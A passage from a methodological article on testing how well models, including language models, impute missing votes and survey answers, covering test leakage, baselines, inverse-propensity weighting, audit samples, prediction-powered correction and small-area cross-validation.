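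Kim and Lee tested one model under three designs, using 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from the US General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. They reduced each question to two possible answers. They scored individual-level predictions by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" answer a higher probability of "yes" than a randomly chosen "no" answer. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

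| Hidden answers | AUC | Predicted shares within 5 points of the survey's |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers chosen at random | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The model's estimate of support for a new proposition would usually be more than 5 points off, but someone who saw only the first row might trust it. The drop from the first row to the second hardly shows in the individual scores. When Kim and Lee hid single answers, about nine-tenths of that year's answers to the same question stayed in the training data, and these nearly reveal the share.

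### How the answers leak into the test

A leak occurs when the model gets information during the test that it would not have in real use. Leaks usually make the score too high.

When votes are hidden at random, the simplest leak comes from statistics computed before the hiding, such as each proposition's average, because they include the hidden votes. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Participants may write both "ban fake accounts" and "delete fake accounts", and a model can predict someone's hidden vote on one by copying their vote on the other. This is legitimate if the votes that are actually missing also have near-duplicates, but it exaggerates how well the model will do on propositions without them. On Polis, an evaluator should also leave out the "agree" votes that the platform automatically records for a proposition's author, which Gelauff describes, because predicting such a vote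 correctly gives no information about what the author thinks.

When whole participants are hidden, the test can mislead if the profiles used to predict their answers contain information that the application won't have. Hou and Wang point out that party identification or earlier attitudes can carry a lot of information about a political question. A test that includes them is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in an application that will have only age, sex and region. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, Suh, Moon and Chang (2025) fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B to predict answers to opinion polls, where random guessing gets 28% right. The model got 50.6% right from demographics alone, and 56.3% when it also had three of the person's earlier answers.

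Hiding a whole question achieves little if a reworded version stays in the data. Survey designers usually add and drop questions in thematic blocks, so Kim and Lee repeated their test of missing years with entire blocks removed. The proportion of shares predicted to within 5 points fell only from 73.6% to 72.8%, which suggests that the model was not relying on a few similar questions. A language model's training text may also include published results of the survey used in the test. Kim and Lee checked for this with the 2021 survey, whose answers should not have been in that text, and the model did no worse on it than on earlier years. This is reassuring about their model, but the same check on a newer model requires a newer survey.

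*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, hid answers by group. To imitate people whom a disaster had permanently displaced, it deleted all answers to one block of questions from respondents who met at least two criteria of vulnerability. This removed 60% of the answers in that block. The respondents' other answers remained, so the test covers vulnerable people who stop responding partway and would overestimate accuracy for those who never respond. Leaving out one area at a time applies the same idea to geography.

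If a test ignores when votes were cast, information from later votes can leak into training. Suppose a scandal about fake accounts breaks halfway through a consultation and support for identity checks jumps. If the evaluator hides votes at random, the model can use votes from after the scandal to predict others from the same days, which it could not have done while the consultation was running. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes random splitting as simple and widely used. Another common method hides each person's last action, but people stop at different times, so one person's last vote may come before thousands of votes in the training data. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for detecting such problems, found leakage in 89% of the test cases when this method was applied to a shopping dataset. *Time to Split* (2025) recommends a single cut-off date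 for everyone, with all later actions kept out of training. On Polis, a cut-off also tests the model on recently added propositions, which have the most missing votes to impute.

### What to compare a score with

Whether an accuracy of 73% is good depends on what simpler methods achieve on the same hidden votes. At a minimum, it should be compared with predicting the proposition's most common vote for everyone. Polis's column averages amount to this if they are rounded to "agree" or "disagree". On a proposition that 90% of people support, this method is 90% accurate without using any information about individuals. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of true agrees predicted correctly and the share of true disagrees predicted correctly, so always predicting the majority vote scores 50%.

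A second comparison is with a conventional statistical model that has the same information, and a third is with people's own consistency when they answer the same question twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, report all three. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey. They answered them again two weeks later. In the November 2026 revision, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 different information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions:

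| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, from demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, from the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, from the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees, from demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| A smaller language model trained on interviews and survey answers | 75.2% |
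| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics raised accuracy by only about one point over predicting the most common answer for everyone. Interviews and survey answers together raised it by 13.5 points, two-thirds of the gap between that baseline's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers. The extra information did not help in five economic games, where Claude's average error with the full information was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

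The decision trees did about as well as Claude on the survey questions, but the comparison is uneven because the trees had learned from other participants' answers to the same question, while Claude had the interviews. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) discusses the same imbalance and treats conventional models as a reference for what the available data can support, rather than as equal competitors. When filling gaps in a vote matrix, other people's votes on the proposition are normally available, so a language model should have to beat the trees. This comparison isn't possible for a proposition that nobody has voted on, because the trees would have no votes to learn from.

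To limit leaks, Park and colleagues removed the questions being predicted from the survey answers that Claude received. They also screened 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for overlap and dropped 27 survey questions as a result. Even so, interviewees had directly stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions. Hou and Wang call success on such questions retrieval rather than prediction. Retrieval is a fair way to fill gaps if interviews will be available in practice, but a platform that has only votes cannot expect the same accuracy. Three members of Park's team have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

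A good model can in principle predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, although people's own consistency is often described as a ceiling. Suh and colleagues, for example, use a figure of 81.7% from another survey as an upper bound on accuracy. Suppose Ana leans towards identity checks and would say "agree" nine times out of ten, independently each time. Her answers on two occasions match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, while a model that always predicts "agree" for her is right 90% of the time. The retest figure is a useful benchmark because it shows that much of the gap between 72.8% and 100% comes from people's own inconsistency, but a model that reaches it may still have room to improve.

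### When the filled-in answers feed an analysis

Analysts often impute answers to calculate something else from the completed data, such as how strongly an opinion correlates with political ideology. Holtdirk and colleagues argue that the imputed answers must then preserve relationships between variables and reflect how uncertain the missing answers are. The standard method is multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, runs the analysis on each completed dataset and combines the results. The more the results vary, the wider the final margin of error. Always filling in the most likely answer would hide this uncertainty.

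Their main experiment used 140 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. For each question they took 500 people with complete answers, deleted half of the answers to that question and filled them in again. They then estimated the relationship between the opinion and ideology, with a 95% interval, and checked whether the interval contained the value from the full data. They deleted answers in three ways: purely at random, depending on the person's ideology, or depending on the answer itself. These are the percentages of intervals that contained the full-data value, which ideally would be 95:

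| | Random deletion | Depends on ideology | Depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imputation, gaps left out | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| MICE with decision trees | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Language model, no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| Language model, 100 examples | 91% | 88% | 88% |

The language model is gpt-oss-120b, and the examples are other respondents' complete answers. MICE is a standard family of imputation methods, and predictive mean matching fills a gap with a real answer from someone with a similar predicted value. With 100 examples, the language model's typical error was about the same as that of predictive mean matching. Its intervals were 16–27% narrower, but they contained the full-data value less often under the first two kinds of deletion. When Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test many times on two questions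 with another language model, they traced such misses to biased estimates, not to overly narrow intervals. The language model also took about 15 minutes on specialised hardware, while the conventional methods took seconds. The decision-tree version shows why the criteria differ. It scored best at predicting individual answers under the first two kinds of deletion, but its intervals missed the full-data value far too often.

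Leaving the gaps empty did surprisingly well, partly because the task was to estimate a regression slope, which can stay accurate under selective deletion that would badly distort a support share. Holtdirk and colleagues also tested only one kind of relationship, with gaps in one variable at a time, whereas nearly every column of a deliberation platform's vote matrix has gaps.

When deletion depended on the answer, every method that learned from the remaining answers reproduced their skewed distribution. The language model that was given no examples came closest to the true distribution because it had not learned from the skewed answers.

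### Votes that people chose to cast

Holtdirk and colleagues could measure the effect of selective deletion because they deleted the votes themselves. In a real consultation, all the held-out votes come from people who chose to vote, on propositions the platform selected for them.

Such selection can reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, Tian and Ekstrand (2020) simulated users whose preferences they knew completely, then recorded only some of the items each user liked. In half of their settings, popular items were more likely to be recorded. They compared a perfect recommender, which used the true preferences, with a rule that recommended the most popular items to everybody. In the setting that best matched purchases on the video-game store Steam, the usual test, scored by recall (the share of a user's hidden items that appear in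 the recommendations), ranked the perfect recommender higher in only 5% of runs. In one setting modelled on film ratings, the popularity rule scored higher in every run on all four measures. In nine of the twelve settings, however, the perfect recommender scored higher in at least 86% of runs on every measure.

The perfect recommender often suggested obscure games that the user would have liked, but it lost because the test counted any recommendation without a recorded purchase as a failure. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation*, later found that the standard test underestimated every algorithm in a similar simulation. According to Otero and Parapar (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, evaluators still commonly treat missing feedback as dislike. Vote matrices avoid this mistake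 because they record disagreement explicitly, so an evaluator can ignore the empty cells. But propositions with many votes still dominate the test.

### Weighting the errors

If some votes are more likely to be recorded than others, an evaluator can compensate by giving more weight to errors on the rarely recorded ones. This is inverse-propensity weighting, where "propensity" means the chance that a vote enters the data. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied it to recommender systems. Number the person–proposition pairs from 1 to N. Let eₖ be 1 if the prediction for pair k is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let pₖ be the chance that this pair's vote is recorded. The estimate is:

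estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum of eₖ / pₖ over the recorded pairs

This works because each pair enters the sum with probability pₖ and then contributes eₖ / pₖ, so its expected contribution is pₖ × eₖ / pₖ = eₖ. Adding the expected contributions of all N pairs and dividing by N gives the true error rate. The model must not have been fitted to the votes used in the test. An evaluator who tests on a random 15% of the recorded votes has to multiply each pₖ by 0.15.

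Here is an example with 1,000 pairs, in which all the recorded votes serve as the test:

| | Popular propositions | Neglected propositions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that a vote is recorded | 40% | 4% |
| True error rate of the model | 10% | 40% |
| Recorded votes | 200 | 20 |
| Errors among the recorded votes | 20 | 8 |

The true error rate over all pairs is 25%. The error rate on the recorded votes is 28 / 220 = 12.7%, about half the true rate. Weighting multiplies each error on a popular proposition by 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 and each error on a neglected one by 1 / 0.04 = 25. The weighted error rate is (20 × 2.5 + 8 × 25) / 1,000 = 25%, which matches the true rate.

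Results on real data are more mixed. The Coat dataset contains ratings of coats by 290 people, each of whom rated 24 coats of their own choice and 16 chosen at random. In *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the self-chosen ratings. Its precision, the share of predicted high ratings that really were high, was 0.664 on the random ratings but only 0.454 on the self-chosen ones. Weighting raised the second figure to 0.655, close to the result on the random ratings. AUC was 0.791 on the random ratings and 0.751 on the self-chosen ones, and the same weighting raised the latter only to 0.760, closing less than a quarter of the gap. The self-chosen ratings made the model look worse here but better in the worked example, so an evaluator can't guess the direction of the bias in advance.

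Weighting becomes unreliable when some chances are tiny. In the example, the eight errors on neglected propositions account for four-fifths of the estimate, and their number depends on luck. With ten errors the estimate would be 30%, and with six it would be 20%. The estimate's typical error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the same number of pairs chosen at random. Analysts often cap the weights to limit this variation, and one of the checks in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* required weights of no more than 10. Capping the weights at 10 here would make the estimate steadier but lower it to 13%, close to the unweighted figure.

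The chances may also be unknown. If the analyst believed that votes on neglected propositions had an 8% chance of being recorded, when the true chance was 4%, the estimate would be 15%. On Polis, an analyst might reconstruct how likely the platform was to show a proposition, but would still have to estimate how likely the person was to vote on it after seeing it. If people skip propositions they dislike, that chance depends on the missing vote itself, and the analyst cannot determine it from the recorded votes alone. Randomly collected ratings could help correct the estimated chances, but *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) notes that they are costly and therefore scarce.

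Weighting cannot correct for a participant-proposition pair that had no chance of receiving a vote. If the platform had never shown the neglected propositions, their errors would be missing from the sum, and the formula would give 50 / 1,000, or 5%, as if every prediction about them were correct. Tian and Ekstrand make the same point about products that a store never showed to a customer. Such pairs are common on deliberation platforms, because participants who leave early cannot vote on propositions that others write later. The evaluator can exclude these pairs and limit the accuracy claim to the rest, or ask the people who left to vote on the propositions they missed.

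## Collecting new answers as a random check

An evaluator can ask people about randomly chosen items instead of relying on the votes they chose to cast. The best-known experiments of this kind come from music and shopping.

### Random ratings of songs and coats

Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo! Music's internet radio service, could rate any song they heard from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. In August and September 2006, researchers gave each volunteer listener ten songs chosen at random from a list of 1,000 and asked for a rating of every one. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares these ratings with the ones the same people had given by choice, using the 5,400 listeners who had enough ratings of both kinds.

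Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs than among the chosen ones. About 1,700 times, a listener happened to rate the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so changes of mind don't explain the difference. From the two sets, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating was to be in Yahoo's records, depending on its value:

| Rating the listener would give | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
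|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it was recorded | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to enter the data as a one-star opinion. Yet 78% of listeners said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 37% for songs that left them neutral. They probably rarely heard songs they hated, because they had taught the station to avoid them. Marlin and colleagues point out that the difference between the two sets does not by itself prove that a listener's opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, because a model that used more of each listener's recorded ratings might account for the difference. But 65% of listeners said their opinion did affect whether they rated a song.

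The predictions of a standard model that did not account for this were off by 1.21 stars on average for the random ratings. Making the model more complex reduced its error on the chosen ratings but slightly increased it on the random ones. The researchers then estimated the five percentages above from 400 other listeners and built them into the model, which lowered the error on the random ratings to 0.71 stars. About 4,000 random ratings were therefore enough to correct much of the error in a model trained on about 218,000 chosen ones. A version that could adjust the percentages itself still had a lower error than the standard model, but one well above 0.71.

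*Recommendations as Treatments*, which introduced the Coat data, reports a similar comparison for both datasets. Weighting matrix factorisation to correct for selection reduced its average error on the random ratings from 1.15 to 0.81 stars for songs and from 0.92 to 0.86 for coats. Selection seems to have increased the error much more for songs, although the weights were also estimated differently. The song weights used 5% of the random ratings, while the coat weights used only features of the shoppers and the coats.

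The random ratings cover very little of either matrix. According to *Multiple Robust Learning for Recommendation* (2022), the Yahoo test set has 54,000 ratings, or 1% of the 5.4 million possible pairs of 5,400 listeners and 1,000 songs. That is plenty for estimating an average error, because the songs were chosen at random. But the listeners had clicked on a link to join, and every song already had at least 500 ratings, so the results may not hold for people who never volunteer or for songs that hardly anyone has rated.

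### Whether selected data can rank the models

Tian and Ekstrand's simulations showed that selection can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Recommendations as Treatments* reports a simulation with the same result. The researchers filled in a complete matrix of film ratings, then revealed 5% of it, with high ratings much more likely to appear. One set of predictions changed some one-star ratings to five stars, and another changed an equal number of four-star ratings to five. The first set was worse, with a true average error of 0.10 stars against 0.03. On the revealed ratings it looked better, with an error of 0.01 against 0.17, because hardly any one-star ratings had been revealed.

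Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, looked for the same problem in real data. They took 45 recommendation models, from a simple popularity rule to several kinds of matrix factorisation, and ranked them twice. One ranking came from an ordinary test on hidden parts of a sparse dataset. The other came from a smaller, much denser set of answers:

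- For MovieLens, a film-rating site with 32 million recorded ratings, 51 users had said how much they wanted to watch each of a large pool of films.
- For KuaiRec, which records how much of each short video people watched on the Kuaishou platform, the dense part covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and is 99.6% complete.

Training the 45 models with different settings produced 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. Parajuli and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

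On MovieLens, the highest tau was 0.43, for recommendation lists of 100 films. This means that about 72% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance. For lists of ten films, the highest tau was 0.29. The model that did best on the dense data for ten-film lists came 40th in the ordinary test that best matched the dense ranking, and no higher than 23rd in the other ordinary tests. On KuaiRec, tau was negative under every design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, about four in five pairs were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

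The dense answers are not a perfect standard. Only 51 people judged the MovieLens films, and those films came from recommendation algorithms, which favour popular titles and may have made the two MovieLens rankings agree more than they should. In KuaiRec, watching a video to the end is only an indirect sign of liking it, and models designed for star ratings had to treat watching time as a rating. KuaiRec's data also do not preserve the order of events, so its ordinary test could not separate earlier from later behaviour. Parajuli and colleagues did not work out how much each of these factors contributed.

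Tests of imputed votes can ignore empty cells, so the reversal on KuaiRec is no reason to expect held-out votes to rank imputation methods backwards. But agreement differed so much from one dataset to the other that a ranking from selected votes needs to be checked separately on each platform.

### Drawing an audit sample

The equivalent check for a consultation is an audit sample. Suppose that the organisers of the French consultation want to report support for identity checks among all 8,968 participants, and a model has filled in the missing votes. The audit would go like this:

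1. Save the model's predictions, so that nobody can adjust them once answers come in.
2. List the participants who did not vote on the proposition and draw some of them by chance.
3. Ask them to vote, with the same wording and the same options as on the platform.
4. Record what happened to every pair drawn, including passes, refusals and messages that got no reply.
5. For each answer, calculate the actual vote minus the imputed one, counting "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0.

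The difference in step 5 is −1 if the model wrongly imputed "agree", +1 if it wrongly imputed "disagree" and 0 if it was right. Its average over the audit estimates how far the imputed share is from the true one for these people. It would also be worth asking a few participants again about propositions they have already voted on, as happened by accident in the Yahoo study, to see how many apparent errors are really people changing their answers.

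The number of answers needed depends on how much these differences vary. Suppose 20% of imputed votes are wrong, half in each direction, so that the average difference is 0. The variance is then the average squared difference, 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20. The 95% margin of error for n answers is 1.96 × √(0.20 / n), so a margin of 0.03 requires 854 answers. A poll without a model has a variance of 0.25 on an evenly split proposition and needs 1,067 answers for the same margin, so imputation that is 80% accurate saves only a fifth of the interviews.

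Each group in the report needs its own 854 answers for the same precision, so an organiser who wants separate figures for city and village has to audit 1,708 people. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is still 4.2 points, because it combines the errors of both estimates. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,708 answers from each group.

Auditing all 559 propositions in this way would take about 477,000 answers, more than four times the number of votes the consultation collected. A more realistic plan is to audit only the few propositions that might go into the final report. Choosing them by their imputed support does not bias the audit, because the answers are new.

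A single audit of 854 pairs drawn from the whole matrix would estimate the overall percentage of wrong votes to within about 2.7 points, which is precise enough to test a claim of 80% accuracy. It would include only one or two pairs per proposition, too few to correct any particular share. Asking each person about ten propositions makes the audit cheaper because it needs fewer people, but one person's errors tend to resemble each other. If those errors have a correlation of 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the audit needs about 1,240 answers from 124 people to reach the same precision.

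The organisers can also make some pairs more likely to be selected, such as those involving neglected propositions, and weight the answers to compensate. These weights are based on selection chances that the organisers set themselves, unlike the weights for votes that people chose to cast.

### When people do not answer

People selected at random can still ignore the question. Participants who left early are probably hard to reach, and they account for many of the missing votes. Suppose the organisers draw 1,000 people and 854 answer. Without any assumption about the other 146, the corrected share could lie anywhere in a range 14.6 points wide, even before sampling error.

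Hou and Wang narrow such a range by limiting how much the model's average error could differ between the people who answered and everyone in the target population. If the average error among the 146 who did not answer is within 20 points of the average among those who did, the correction can be off by at most 0.146 × 20 = 2.9 points, in addition to the 3-point margin for chance. The limit for a gap between two groups is the sum of the limits for each group.

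Replacing people who refuse with willing ones hides the problem without reducing it. The money is better spent choosing some of the 146 at random and trying much harder to reach them, by telephone or with a payment. Some who reply will pass, so the organisers need to decide beforehand whether to count a pass as a third kind of answer or as missing.

Even a complete audit of this kind covers only people who joined the consultation. A claim about the French public requires answers from a random sample of the public, including people who have never heard of the platform.

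### Correcting the estimate

An audit that finds an error can also remove it. For any population and any model,

true share = average prediction + average of (actual vote − prediction)

The average prediction is known, because the model has made a prediction for everyone. The audit estimates the average difference between people's actual votes and those predictions. If the model puts support at 62% and the audited votes are on average 7 percentage points lower than their predictions, the corrected estimate is 55%. The model's bias cancels out, however large it is, because it enters the two averages with opposite signs.

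Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that, for averages, it follows the logic of the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used for decades.

Taking the predictions at full strength can make the estimate less precise, so the general version multiplies them by a weight λ:

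estimate = λ × average prediction + average of (actual vote − λ × prediction)

For any fixed λ, the estimate is still right on average. With λ = 0 it is a plain poll, and with λ = 1 it is the formula above. Suppose there are n human answers and M further people for whom only the prediction is available. Write V for the variance of the actual votes, W for the variance of the predictions and C for their covariance, which is positive when the model tends to predict "agree" for people who do agree. The variance of the estimate is

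(V − 2λC + λ²W) / n + λ²W / M

The term on the left comes from the audit, and the term on the right from having predictions for only M people. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ = C / (W × (1 + n / M))

Hou and Wang work through a case with 100 human answers and 900 further profiles, where V = 0.25, W = 0.09 and C = 0.09. The best weight is 0.09 / (0.09 × 1.11) = 0.9, and the variance is 0.00169. A plain poll of the same 100 people has a variance of 0.0025, so matching the corrected estimate would take a plain poll of 0.25 / 0.00169, or about 148 people. Asking the model repeatedly about the same 900 profiles would not help, because M counts distinct people.

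In a consultation the model has a prediction for every participant, so the M term disappears. These are the numbers of answers needed for a 3-point margin if the model is equally accurate for people who agree and people who disagree:

| | Plain poll (λ = 0) | Full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, 20% of predictions wrong | 1,067 | 854 | 683 (λ = 0.60) |
| Even split, 10% wrong | 1,067 | 427 | 384 (λ = 0.80) |
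| 90% agree, 10% wrong | 384 | 400 | 234 (λ = 0.49) |

In the last row, a model that is 90% accurate makes the estimate slightly worse than a plain poll's unless the analyst gives the model's predictions less weight. Predicting "agree" for everybody would be just as accurate, but those predictions would not covary with the actual votes, so they would not reduce the number of interviews needed.

### How much the correction gains in practice

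With the best weight and predictions for a very large number of people, n answers give an estimate about as precise as n / (1 − R²) answers would without predictions, where R² is the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. In Hou and Wang's example, R² is 0.36. Gains were smaller in real surveys when Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two US surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health, using a large census survey as the source of further profiles. Conventional models gave gains of 7–12%, so 100 answers were as precise as 107 to 112 would be without predictions. Language models gave smaller gains. Gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health outcomes, and they were smaller for regression coefficients than for averages. These predictions used only background facts such as age and education. A deliberation platform also has people's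 other votes, which may improve the predictions.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers to three questions, on daily calorie intake, standard of living and the US Supreme Court. They generated the answers in four ways, using small language models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Averaged over the three questions:

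| | Error of the estimated mean | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers alone | 35–86% | – |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 7–19% | −32% to −43% |
| Corrected, best λ | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

The largest gain on any single question was 14%, for calorie intake. The fall from 35–86% to 3–5% came almost entirely from the human answers. The best weights averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected figures were close to plain averages of the 100 human answers.

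Human answers can also improve the model, but the analyst then needs separate answers for the correction. Krsteski and colleagues divided a budget of 1,000 answers between the two uses. The error was lowest when 20% went to training and 80% to correction. Larger training shares brought bigger average gains in precision but also more error and uncertainty, and they recommend keeping most of the answers for correction. They tested this only on the calorie question. Hou and Wang mention cross-fitting as a way to avoid the choice. The analyst trains on one part of the data, corrects with another, then swaps them.

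Correcting the overall average can make the estimate for a particular group worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the same correction to everyone, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. Estimates for five other groups, defined by race or income, improved.

The gains are larger if more of the human answers go to the questions where the model helps least. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that each question should get answers in proportion to the square root of the variance left after correction. Suppose this variance is 0.16 for one proposition and 0.04 for another, and there are 300 answers to divide. The rule gives 200 to the first and 100 to the second, and the sum of the two estimates' variances is 10% lower than with 150 each.

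Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the rule on two surveys, using answers generated by GPT-4o for one about economic behaviour and by Gemini 2.5 Flash for a political one. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first survey and 40 of 133 in the second. With equal numbers of human answers per question, correction reduced squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Dividing the human answers better among questions raised these reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%. The variance left after correction is unknown before anyone has answered, so they predicted it from the wording of questions in past surveys. Poor predictions make the result less precise but do not bias it. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might get a positive weight more often.

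### What a simulated respondent is worth

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the accuracy of current models as an equivalent number of survey respondents, which makes them easy to compare with an audit. Each model estimated what percentage of a population chose each answer. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error over many questions equals that of a random sample of r people. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a sample of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 49 has one of about 7.

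On 961 questions from older surveys, the estimates of sixteen models were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 23 people, depending on the model. On 250 questions from polls in October and November 2026, which were too recent to be in the training data, the range was 7 to 49. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate both times. Part of the rise is because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better. On Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, Claude's estimates were as accurate as surveying 17 people.

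Combining models hardly helps because their errors are related. On the older questions, all sixteen together were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that an imputed share is right.

An analyst can add a model's estimate to a poll of n people by treating it as r extra respondents. If a poll of 100 people finds 50% support and a model worth 25 respondents estimates 60%, the combined figure is (100 × 50 + 25 × 60) / 125 = 52%. With the weight set to r, the combined figure is on average as accurate as a poll of n + r people. Unlike the correction from an audit, this method leaves some of the model's bias in the answer to each question. Accuracy also varies widely between questions, and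 the worst tenth of the older questions produced half of Claude's squared error.

The better method depends on the number of human answers. With 100 answers, a correction with gains like those of Wei and Zhu is equivalent to adding 7 to 12 people, while pooling with the strongest model is equivalent to adding 23 to 49. With 1,000 answers, the correction is equivalent to adding 70 to 120 people, and pooling still only 23 to 49. This comparison is rough because it uses different surveys and models, but it suggests that pooling is mainly useful when human answers are very scarce.

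Real answers also make the models more accurate. On 246 questions from weekly US polls, Claude's estimates alone were as accurate as a survey of 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised this number by 1.5. Giving Claude the real results of three other questions from the same poll raised it by 7, and giving it the results of half the poll's questions raised it by 19. However, with a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking people every question gave more accurate results than leaving half the questions to Claude. Asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with Claude's estimates was as accurate as surveying 81 people per question. Asking 100 people half the questions and having Claude use their answers to predict the rest was as accurate as surveying 72.

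Giving Claude the true result for the whole population improved its estimates most for groups such as women, young voters or Republicans. Its unaided estimates for twenty groups were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group. With the overall result, they were as accurate as a survey of 163. Using the overall result as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as a survey of 15, so Claude added information about how the groups differ.

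Much of the gain comes from a simple adjustment. Suppose a model estimates 60% support overall and 70% among women, and a poll shows that true overall support is 50%. The model's error for women is probably similar to its overall error, so the analyst subtracts the same 10 points and estimates 60% for women. With this adjustment alone, Claude's group estimates were as accurate as a poll of 116 respondents. These results are averages over all groups and questions, and they come from one pollster's surveys around one US election, with published percentages used as the true values.

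## Cross-validating estimates for small groups and areas

A survey may reach hundreds of women or young voters but only a handful of people in one district, and the share of that handful who hold a view is a poor standard for judging a model. In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, Buttice and Highton (2013) calculate that a US survey of 1,500 people would expect more than 100 respondents only in California and Texas, and fewer than 20 in each of 25 states. With 20 respondents and evenly split opinion, a state's direct estimate has a typical error of 11 percentage points.

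The real differences between places are often smaller than that. Suppose a survey has 25 respondents in each of many districts, so that direct estimates have a typical error of 10 points, while the true shares typically lie 5 points above or below an overall average of 50%. An analyst could report the direct estimates, give every district the overall average, or blend the two. The Fay–Herriot formula would give a district's own data a weight of 25 / (25 + 100) = 20%. These are the average squared errors, in squared percentage points:

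| | Compared with the same respondents | Compared with 25 new respondents | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Blend | 80 | 120 | 20 |
| Overall average | 125 | 125 | 25 |

A comparison with the same respondents ranks the direct estimate first, even though it is the worst method, because it reproduces their answers exactly, including the noise. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, call this double-dipping. A comparison with new respondents ranks the methods correctly. Each figure in that column is too high by 100, the sampling variance of the new direct estimates, so subtracting 100 gives the true errors. An evaluator with a second, independent survey could do this, but most have only one survey and must split it.

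### Leaving out one respondent at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation hides one respondent, predicts that person's answer from everyone else's, and repeats this for every respondent. It is popular because software can approximate the result without refitting the model each time. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) ...* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the method identifies good models for MRP.

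They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people and drew a sample of 1,000 from each. Every person had four characteristics, two of which strongly affected the opinion:

- The "bias" variable also strongly affected who entered the sample. Age played this role in the invented town at the start, where the survey reached too many older people. Leaving such a variable out biases the population estimate.
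- The "precision" variable had little effect on who entered the sample. Leaving it out makes the population estimate less precise but does not bias it.

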